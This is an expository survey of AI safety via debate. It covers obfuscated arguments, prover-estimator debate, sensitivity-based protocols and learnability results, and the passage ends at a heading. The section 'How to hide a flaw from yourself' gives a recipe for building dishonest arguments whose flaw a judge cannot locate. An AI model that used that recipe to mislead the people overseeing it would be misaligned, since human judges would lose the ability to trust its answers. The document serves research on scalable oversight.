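These debates, held at OpenAI, also led to cross-examination. The questions included ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were paid online workers, and many of the first were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected judges who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer.

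A debater had to break the answer into smaller claims, the opponent objected to one of them, and the debate continued on that claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The dishonest side still found a way to win, by building a long argument in which a few steps were false and nobody, including the dishonest debater, knew which ones. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to go through every claim. At each early split, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

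An honest debater who cannot find the false step can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, the other says there is a flaw somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be right.

The dishonest arguments were hard to recognise by their length or their dependence on every step, because the honest arguments in these debates were also long and depended on most of their steps. When the team wrote out two of the honest arguments, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The largest disagreement about any last claim was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought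 was probably too much to ask.

As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct an argument whose flaws the honest debater couldn't find for every physics question they had studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for these arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement *S*. She picks another statement *B* that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and makes two claims:

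- *B* implies *S*.
- If "*B* implies *S*" is true, then *S* is true.

Together these two claims prove *S*. In logic, "*B* implies *S*" is false only when *B* is true and *S* is false. Since *S* is false here, the first claim is false if *B* is true, and the second is false if *B* is false. So exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *B* is true.

Alice can defend each claim the same way, with a new 50-50 statement each time. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 possible last claims, and only one is false. Alice can do this without knowing which one.

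In ordinary language, the recipe is to pick a claim related to the question that is probably true if Alice's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer.

Their other example is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and a standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number *X* and claim that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. If she chooses *X* well, the two claims are equally likely to be false. If Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the smaller factor, he would find it after about 1,000 rounds and so factor the number.

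A false claim still has at least one false half, but the halving protocol also assumes that Bob can tell which half is false, and here he can't. In the debate about counting primes, he couldn't because the question itself was too hard. Here the question is easy and both debaters know the answer, but Alice chooses to split it into hard questions.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater can explain to the judge that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring, so if nobody finds a mistake in that proof, there probably isn't one. They worry more about the physics arguments, where an expert who has solved many problems may only have a feeling that an approach is suspicious.

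### Writing everything out

A written transcript avoids obfuscated arguments, because Bob can go through every step before he attacks one. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, which she can't do.

This also makes more work for the honest debater. If Alice has written a large software change, she has to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because the appeal of narrowing a dispute was that the debaters would have to explain only a small part of the argument.

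A reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start. The reply was that this works and is close to how the team expected to run debates in practice, but that it covers only arguments short enough to write down. Polynomial-time debaters can then establish only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can also use random numbers. MA is probably much smaller than the PSPACE or NEXP of the earlier theorems. Barnes and Christiano believe the difference matters outside mathematics, because experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer much more often than they can write down an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

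They concluded that one can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is fairly small or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol that uses the second possibility. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. Bob therefore no longer has to find the false step.

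The rules below follow the corrected version of July 2026. Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The verifier draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's figure for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
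2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A rule that everyone knows determines whether the claim is true, given the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers. This also determines his figure for each subclaim.
4. The verifier draws one combination with Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
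5. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and Bob's figure for it carries over.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the draw. If the final claim is about a detail of Alice's argument, a copy of her that hasn't seen the debate has to supply the detail, as in cross-examination.

The rounds count down from *d* to 0. In round *k*, Alice receives

*r*ᵏ · *a* · (result − *p*),

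where *p* is Bob's figure for the current claim, the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *a* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. Since *r* is less than 1, the stakes grow from round to round, and in the last round they are 1.

Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime. Bob runs the standard primality test and gives her claim a probability of 0. Alice splits the possible factors into 100 ranges, chosen so that the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any of them, and claims that none of the ranges contains it. Bob can't find the factor, so he says that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every claim a 99 per cent probability of being true. Every combination of truth values the verifier can draw contains exactly one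 false claim. This makes "the number is prime" false, as Bob said, so Alice earns nothing in this round.

She now picks a range, and the judge checks whether it contains the factor. If she says 99 per cent is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. If she splits the range into 100 smaller ones, Bob gives each of them 99.99 per cent, and she is no better off. To beat Bob she would have to know something about where the factor is, and the obfuscated argument worked only because neither of them knew.

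### Why Bob can find such figures

In this example it is obvious which figures Bob should give. But the theorem requires him to have good figures for any argument Alice might make, including arguments about claims that neither debater can settle.

His figures don't have to be right. It is enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth. Let *g*(*x*) stand for the true answers to the subclaims and *h*(*x*) for Bob's probabilities. A test *f* looks at the question, a combination of answers *z* and Bob's probabilities, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Bob's figures are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test that Alice could cheaply carry out,

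| E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*))] with true answers *z* − E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*))] with *z* drawn from *h*(*x*) | < δ,

where E is the average over the questions and the draws. The payment rule in each round is a test of this kind, so if no test succeeds, Alice's expected gain in a round is at most about 2δ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's figures by repeated correction. They start by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If one of Alice's tests can tell these figures from the truth, they adjust the figures to make that test work less well, then look for another. For instance, if Alice notices that Bob is too optimistic about code that handles dates, they correct this by running her own check for such code and lowering his figures there. A standard result about this method (online gradient descent) shows that the number of corrections is at most about 2^*q*/δ²,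 however hard the subclaims are. The finished Bob is a list of corrections, each using Alice's own abilities, so his work is comparable to hers.

However, this procedure "cannot be run", in the paper's words, because each correction compares Bob's figures with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a small, successful Bob exists but not how to find him, so training would have to do that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving Bob several training updates for every update to Alice, so that he is always close to the best reply to her current strategy. The construction of Bob depends on Alice's strategy being fixed first. A later protocol by Li and colleagues for the same problems removes this dependence.

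Bob also needs to be able to do everything Alice can. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### What Theorem 6.1 promises

The theorem covers questions for which a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a machine with access to the judge could check in a given time. This is narrower than NP with an oracle, where only a "yes" needs a proof. The proof must break down into subclaims, round after round, until the judge can settle one directly. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, although she doesn't have to write the whole proof. The argument must also be stable, with a constant ρ limiting how fast errors can grow from one level to the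 next. The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ.

- Completeness: if these conditions hold, an honest Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob against whom her average payoff is at most *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η can be as small as we like.

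If the conditions hold for most questions but not all, completeness still holds for most questions. Soundness doesn't require stability or that Alice can answer the subclaims.

If Alice answers 10 per cent of the questions wrongly, a good Bob can hold her to slightly more than 90 per cent of what she would earn by being honest. Theorem 6.2 applies this to training. If Alice chooses her best strategy, knowing that Bob will choose the best reply, she answers nearly all questions correctly. When each of the proof's allowances is 1 per cent, she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

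Bob's work grows quickly as η shrinks. The proof bounds it at O(*q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/η²) steps, each of which may call on Alice. Suppose every claim rests on five subclaims, all of them true, and needs a majority of the five. Then ρ is 5/3. With ten rounds there are about 9.8 million last claims, and an honest Alice earns about 0.0036. If η is 1 per cent of that, Bob needs about 10¹⁶ steps for every bit of the question by this formula, ignoring constant factors, so checking all 9.8 million claims would be much quicker. Bob's method gains an advantage only as arguments get deeper, because each extra round multiplies the number of last claims by 5 but his work by only about 2.8. The formula is an upper bound that holds for any Alice, and a real Bob may need far fewer steps. Even so, "comparable to hers" describes how the two workloads grow with *q* held fixed, not how large either would be in practice.

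### Why a true argument can lose

Suppose someone assigns probabilities to the combinations of subclaim answers so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Under Definition 5.3, the argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors in different subclaims are related.

This lets an honest Alice catch Bob. If his figure for a true claim is too low by *e*, then either his figures for the subclaims are inconsistent with it, and she earns money from the inconsistency, or at least one of them is wrong by *e*/ρ or more, and she continues with that subclaim. The error may be smaller there by a factor of ρ, but the stakes are larger by the same factor, so Bob can't lose less money by spreading his lie out.

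Now suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false. When she gives her subclaims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 99 per cent chance of being true. He gave the same figures in the prime-number debate, and they are consistent with his answer. Alice knows that all 100 subclaims are true, but whichever one she challenges, Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point.

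If the argument instead needs only a majority of its 99 subclaims to be true, Bob can't do this. For the conclusion to be certainly false, every combination of true and false subclaims he allows must include at least 50 false ones. The probabilities he gives the subclaims then average at most 49/99, so at least one is below 50 per cent, and Alice can challenge that subclaim.

| Alice's argument | Bob's figures when he says the conclusion is false | Alice's expected gain from her best challenge |
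|---|---|---|
| False, with one unknown flaw in 100 subclaims | 99% for each subclaim | 0 |
| True, and needs all 100 subclaims | 99% for each subclaim | 0.01 |
| True, and needs a majority of 99 subclaims | below 50% for at least one | more than 0.5 |

The first two rows are the two cases that Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell apart, and the protocol treats both as losing arguments. Setting ρ to 100 would make the second argument count as stable, but with *d* rounds the honest payoff would then be 1/100^(*d*+1), and the debate would be no more efficient than checking last claims at random. In the software example, Alice can't win by presenting code that works only if all of a hundred untested functions are right. She has to provide enough tests that the evidence is convincing even if Bob doubts any one of them.

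Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable requirement when the final claims depend on imprecise human judgement. If Alice has both a stable and an unstable argument for a true answer, training rewards her for using the stable one. If she has only unstable arguments for it, the protocol rejects the answer even though it is true.

### The correction

The preprint of June 2025 had an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and became co-authors of the corrected version. The problem was the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall probability, and its conditional probability is its probability given particular answers to the earlier subclaims. Under the original rules, Bob estimated the subclaims in order, each conditional on the answers so far.

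A study's marginal and conditional error can differ greatly when errors occur together. Suppose 99 studies support a conclusion and a majority is enough to establish it. There is a 1 per cent chance that all 99 are wrong because they rely on the same faulty data, and otherwise all are right. Each study's marginal error is then 1 per cent. But if the first study is wrong, the second must be too, so the second's conditional error is 100 per cent.

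The old definition considered only cases where every conditional error is small, which excludes this example. With conditional errors of at most 1 per cent, the chance that most of the 99 studies are wrong is below 1 in 10⁷⁰, so the majority vote appeared almost perfectly stable. The new definition allows any relation between the errors. In the example, the conclusion is wrong 1 per cent of the time. In the worst case, exactly 50 studies, chosen at random, are wrong together 1.98 per cent of the time, and none are wrong otherwise. Each study still has an error of 1 per cent, but the majority is wrong 1.98 per cent of the time.

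The correction also means that stability must be defined more weakly. The preprint required the conclusion to be more reliable than the subclaims, so ρ was below 1. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the conclusion with about 95 per cent. This is impossible with marginal probabilities, because errors that always occur together make the conclusion wrong as often as the subclaims. If each of 99 subclaims has a 90 per cent probability of being true, the probability that a majority is true could be as low as about 80 per cent.

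### Evidence that fails together

The preprint also contained a theorem that if every judgement has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, a majority vote over them gives a stable argument. A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, attacks this construction. Its author says that nobody who works on debate has checked the post, and presents it as a formal version of a problem that the preprint had already left open.

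The objection relies on the same kind of shared blind spot as the example of the 99 studies. If the pieces of evidence fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls rapidly as more are added. But if they all fail together 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 1 per cent of the time, however many pieces there are. A judge who checks them one at a time sees the same error rate in both cases. Even weak correlation limits the benefit of adding evidence. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two errors, ten billion pieces are worth no more than 100 independent ones.

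The post is also wrong that the shared blind spot is the worst case for a given amount of correlation. The pattern in which just over half the pieces fail together makes the majority wrong almost twice as often. The main point doesn't depend on this claim.

The objection was correct about the majority-vote theorem, which the corrected paper no longer includes. The objection doesn't affect the corrected Theorem 6.1, because Definition 5.3 covers every way the errors could be correlated. A majority of unanimous evidence has a ρ just below 2 whether or not its errors are independent.

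The theorem also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims lead to the correct conclusion. Suppose each of the 99 subclaims is "this study was competently done and found a benefit", and the judge rightly accepts them all. If the studies all used the same faulty data, the majority rule still gives the wrong conclusion. Completeness and soundness don't protect against this, because nobody has misjudged a subclaim. Someone has to notice that the studies aren't independent before accepting the rule, and Alice chooses which studies to present.

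### How much the protocol changes

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post, but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The corrected version keeps the title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

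Irving agreed with her about the significance of the result, but Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested that it should be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments that they threaten only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen them as a completeness problem. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated protects against false arguments, and the difficulty is to do this without also throwing out the honest ones. In her view, the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

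The table above supports her, since the protocol rejects the honest argument that needs all 100 subclaims. She also objected that stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition formally admits such proofs, with a large ρ, but the debate then has no advantage over a random search. Pfau is still right that soundness has some value. A judge can't apply the rule "ignore anything that might be obfuscated", and the theorem replaces it with payments that make obfuscation unprofitable even when nobody can recognise it.

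How useful this is depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in 2020 might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also found it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. No experiment has settled either possibility. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof, which they can see and the judge can't, uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

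## How far a conclusion may depend on any one claim

Prover-estimator debate rejects arguments that a few hidden errors could overturn, but Bob must have learned to give good probabilities. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues enforce the same restriction more directly. Bob calculates how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in its supporting claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob chooses a claim to examine at random, using probabilities from the same calculation.

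In the paper's example, Alice has done a social science research project and says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Suppose everyone agrees to accept her claim if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

1. Alice splits the claim into parts, here one for each paper, and answers yes or no to each part. If her answers don't lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
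2. Bob calculates ρ, the fractional block sensitivity of the conclusion given her answers. If ρ is above a limit fixed in advance, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with odds that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that part, and the debaters return to the first instruction.
4. After *d* splits, the judge answers the last claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

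The proof that an honest Alice always wins assumes that Bob reports ρ correctly. The verifier can make sure he does by asking him for the figures behind ρ.

### Calculating ρ

A set of parts is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the parts she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them gives the right conclusion. Bob doesn't know which block it is, so he needs a way of sampling that works for every sensitive block.

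To define ρ, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B of at least 0. For each part, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest possible total weight:

ρ = max Σ_B *w*_B, where Σ_{B contains *i*} *w*_B ≤ 1 for every part *i*.

A high ρ means that there are many separate places where an error could hide and still overturn the conclusion.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In the dual, the parts have weights instead of the blocks. Each part *i* gets a weight *t*ᵢ of at least 0, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is again ρ:

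ρ = min Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, where Σ_{*i* in B} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

Bob picks part *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. Since the parts Alice answered wrongly have a total weight of at least 1, he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 "yes" answers are wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues work with fractions of a large field. If Alice counts two thirds of the papers as support and the conclusion is false, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which gives ρ = 4.) Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false answer.

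If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the rule requires all 99 papers to support the claim, ρ is 99.

| Alice's argument, with 99 papers | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 99 support the claim | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Majority rule, 80 support it | 31 | 2.6 | 114 |
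| Majority rule, 66 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 882 |
| Majority rule, 55 support it | 6 | 9.2 | 65,000 |
| Majority rule, 50 support it | 1 | 50 | 310 million |
| All 99 must support it | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

The sensitivity ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all its clauses are. If Alice says it is acceptable, ρ is the number of clauses. If she says it is unacceptable because of clause 41, she can be wrong only if clause 41 is acceptable, so ρ is 1. In this protocol, it is therefore easier to defend a claim that something has a fault than a claim that it has none.

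The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the rule also requires a certain dataset to be genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1 because an error about it alone can overturn the conclusion, while each of the 66 papers keeps its weight of 1/17. This raises ρ only to 4.9, and Bob examines the dataset about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent if he chose evenly among the 67 parts. The ε-robustness condition used in the single-prover protocols excludes this argument, because a wrong answer about the dataset can overturn the conclusion.

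The calculation is easy for a majority vote because all the yes votes are alike. A more complicated rule with *q* parts can have almost 2^*q* sensitive blocks, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99 parts. The calculation is therefore practical only if the rule is simple or has few parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable, in the corrected sense, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. Both protocols therefore restrict Alice to the same arguments. If she splits the claim "this number has no factors" into 100 claims, each covering a range of possible factors, ρ is 100 and she loses even if nobody looks for a factor.

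### Five levels of claims

Suppose Alice's answer to the original question is wrong. At the first split, either she breaks a rule and loses, or, with probability at least 1/ρ, Bob picks a part that she answered wrongly. She then has to defend a false answer one level down. The same bound applies there, whatever happened earlier, so the probabilities multiply. After *d* levels, the probability that Alice has lost or is left with a false last claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*, and the judge rejects a false last claim.

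With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1 in 1,024. If every claim has 99 parts, there are about 9.5 billion (99⁵) claims at which the debate could end.

An honest Alice never loses, so the verifier can repeat the debate and reject her answer the first time she loses. With about 4,700 debates, the verifier catches a false answer 99 per cent of the time. In general, about ρ^*d* log *n* debates reduce the chance of missing a false answer to 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the question. For a question of a million bits, that is about 14,000 debates.

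Each of these debates ends with a question to the judge, so the judge answers up to 4,700 questions to settle a single question. The written-transcript protocol needs only one answer from the judge, but its debaters must go through all *q*^*d* last claims, 9.5 billion here. In the sampling protocol, Alice gives 99 answers at each of five levels, or 495 per debate and about 2.3 million in 4,700 debates.

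Bob could combine the two advantages by playing all 4,700 debates, predicting what the judge would say about each last claim, and sending the verifier only one claim where his prediction differs from Alice's answer. The judge would then answer a single question, but Bob would have to predict the judge well.

In the protocol Li and colleagues describe, Bob doesn't need this ability or any knowledge of the subject, only enough understanding of the argument's structure to calculate the odds. Since everyone knows the rule, a simple program could do his job, so nobody would have to worry that he might miss the flaw or lose on purpose.

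Alice's task is much harder, because the proof assumes that she can answer any part directly. In the example, her answer about one paper at the first level depends on 96 million final claims. If she had to work through them all to reach that answer, the protocol would save her very little work. It helps only when she already knows the answer, as an expert might. She also has to be extremely accurate. If 1 in 1,000 of the final answers that Bob samples is wrong, she loses at least one of 4,700 debates about 99 per cent of the time.

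Training doesn't require 4,700 debates on every question, because occasional losses also teach Alice to avoid false answers. But the signal is weak. If she debates 100,000 questions once each and answers 10,000 wrongly, she is guaranteed to lose only about ten of those 10,000 debates.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then determining whether the conclusion is true, with at most an ε chance of error, takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. For ρ = 4, five levels and a 1 per cent chance of error, this is 1,004 questions.

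The bound holds even if an honest Bob works with the judge, both can see the entire tree of claims, and they can talk to Alice as much as they like, choosing each question based on earlier answers.

To see why, suppose the argument is sound and Bob and the judge ask *m* questions. By the definition of ρ, at least one set of claims whose errors could overturn the conclusion receives at most a 1/ρ^*d* share of the questions. Now suppose the judge would reject exactly the claims in that set. The conclusion is then false, but Alice can behave as if the argument were still sound. Bob and the judge notice only if they ask about a claim in the set, which happens with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

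The count includes Bob's predictions, because each prediction is a question to the same black box. The bound therefore limits the total work of the honest side but doesn't rule out protocols where a person answers only once, such as the written transcript.

The proof also assumes that each of the last claims requires the judge to answer a different question. Real arguments often use the same evidence repeatedly. If the 9.5 billion last claims involved only 300 different questions, Bob could ask all 300.

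The most important assumption is that the judge is a black box, meaning that its answer to one question reveals nothing about its answer to another. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers must relax this assumption to make further progress. Chen and colleagues do this in the single-prover protocol of *How to Avoid Debate*, for example, by assuming that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the way such methods need, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. For instance, someone who accepts one clause will probably accept another with nearly the same wording, and the black-box model does not include this.

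They also suggest exploiting limits on Alice's computing power, since Bob may be able to solve the same problems as she can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a separate approach for arguments that fail if any step is wrong. Debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, so that a computer checks every step, and use debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. That would help with a long calculation, but not with a contract in which a person has to approve every clause.

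### What training should converge to

Li and colleagues consider honesty a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, so no other strategy can do better.

Bob has hardly anything to gain from a strategy other than random sampling, but only when the debate is repeated many times. If a particular Alice always hid her false answers under the first paper, a Bob who knew this would catch her more often by going straight there. But random sampling gives him at least a 1 in 1,024 chance per debate of catching any Alice who hides false answers, so after thousands of debates he is almost certain to catch her.

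Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) chooses the best reply to it. The leader picks the strategy that does best given that the follower will reply this way. Alice is the leader. Committing first doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because her strategy works against any Bob. Bob has to go second because the proof constructs his probabilities for one particular Alice.

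Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell whether training has succeeded by comparing Alice's average payoff with the minimum that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice. The test depends on Bob being well trained, since a poorly trained Bob could let a dishonest Alice earn just as much.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Even if an honest strategy wins, the debaters may not learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes more from what the systems have learned than from raw computing power, so a theory of debate should explain how the debaters learn.

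Lechner and colleagues model debaters who answer a series of questions without knowing exactly what convinces the judge. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. After each debate, they learn the verdict but not the right answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers Alice gives.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice can defend her answer with either of two arguments. One argument is decisive: the judge gives the right verdict whatever Bob replies. With the other argument, the verdict is whatever Bob says. Alice knows neither the right answer nor which argument is decisive, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to try. She starts with one at random, keeps it while she wins and drops it when she loses.

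Suppose Bob always agrees with Alice. With probability 1/4, she starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. She then wins every round and never changes her answer, so over *T* rounds she gives at least *T*/4 wrong answers on average. If Bob always contradicts her, she drops each bad combination after one loss and gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however long the series is.

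A common way of defining Bob's goal doesn't require him to contradict Alice. Suppose he wants to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice is right and uses the decisive argument every time, so Bob loses every round whatever he does. By this standard, always agreeing is as good as any other strategy. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose minimising his regret, which here means the number of rounds he loses but could have won.

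The number of wrong answers is provably never more than the sum of the two debaters' regrets. When Alice gives a wrong answer, Bob always has a winning reply. Either she loses the round, which adds to her regret, or he loses a round he could have won, which adds to his.

The example is more a warning about worst-case goals than about ordinary training. Developers would normally reward Bob for every debate he wins against the current Alice, so a Bob who always agreed with her would never be rewarded.

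Lechner and colleagues also prove that debaters who oppose each other can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In their example, one question always gets the same verdict, whatever the debaters argue. Cooperating debaters learn the answer from the first verdict, so they make at most one mistake, but opposing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret may go on answering wrongly half the time forever.

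This happens because the example also contains questions on which Alice can't avoid losing half the rounds. Her worst case is therefore the same whether or not she learns the easy answer, so the criterion permits her to go on guessing. But it also permits her to learn from the first verdict, and she would do that if she wanted to win, so the example doesn't show that competition itself prevents learning.

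For cooperating debaters who don't use randomness, the paper calculates exactly how many mistakes the best learner has to make in the worst case. This number, the debate learning dimension, depends on the set of possible judges and on the length of the debates. If it is infinite, no such learner can keep its mistakes below a fixed number.

Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. Suppose the right answer is yes if one of 40 arguments would convince the judge, and no if none would. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so they know the answer after 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no until then, they make 10 mistakes. But if the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first five times, they have to try every argument at least six times to find it.

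In general, if the dimension is *d* and the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes the debaters make may grow in proportion to *kd*. Lechner and colleagues give a randomised method that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. Learners who are shown the answers, *k* of them wrong, can keep their mistakes close to *k* in a long series. If they see only verdicts, their share of wrong answers may stay well above the share of wrong verdicts.

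### Too many possible arguments

Even debaters who know what convinces the judge have to find good arguments among an enormous number of possible ones. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat *T* times, with *N* possible moves each. If a move is a text of 1,000 bits, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by always making the single move that turned out best. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

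No player can go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, so the paper assumes an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. This oracle isn't enough, because a player who always gives the best reply to past moves is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knew the method could win every round. The paper cites a proof that efficient players with only this oracle can't in general avoid a regret of order √*N*, which is far too large here.

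The oracle can solve the problem by adding a random amount to the score of each move before choosing the best one. The expected regret is then at most proportional to √(*T* ln *N*). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and texts are 1,000 bits long, the average regret per debate falls to about 0.05 after roughly 280,000 debates, up to a constant factor. The paper's main new theorem extends this result to internal regret, a stricter measure that matters in games where the players' interests partly coincide.

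The result assumes an oracle that finds a reply close to the best one, and this is most of the difficulty. Training a language model against its opponent's past arguments produces some reply, but nobody has proved that the reply is close to the best. The theorem also applies to average play, not to the final model. It guarantees only that the players approach an equilibrium, so another theorem has to show that Alice answers correctly at that equilibrium.

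Chen and colleagues added noise to debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and as a judge that couldn't see the passage. They compared ordinary debates with three noisy versions: random changes to the scores the debaters saw, random variation in the debaters' wording, and both together. With both, the judge chose the right answer significantly more often than in ordinary debates (*p* = 0.045, one-sided). Each kind of noise alone also improved accuracy, but not significantly. This is weak evidence, since correcting for testing three versions would remove the significance. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't test whether training converges.

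Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, consider games in which a small set of good moves, unknown at the start, always does better than the rest. Their learning algorithm finds and exploits such a set, and its running time doesn't depend on the total number of moves. They think debate fits this description because most possible sentences are irrelevant to any one question. But their condition may fail when the best argument depends on the opponent's reply. They also haven't yet built a version for large language models.

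## What the theorems assume about the judge

However well the debaters learn to play, the result depends on what the judge says about the last claim. The theorems model the judge as an oracle, which involves four assumptions:

- The judge's answer to a question is by definition the right one.
- The answer depends only on the question, not on who is arguing or how well.
- The debaters can predict the answer.
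- The judge is right on every question that the debate might reach.

If the judge's answer is right by definition, the judge can't be wrong, so the last item adds nothing to the mathematics. It becomes a real assumption when someone wants the winning answer to be true in the real world.

### The judge's answer counts as the truth

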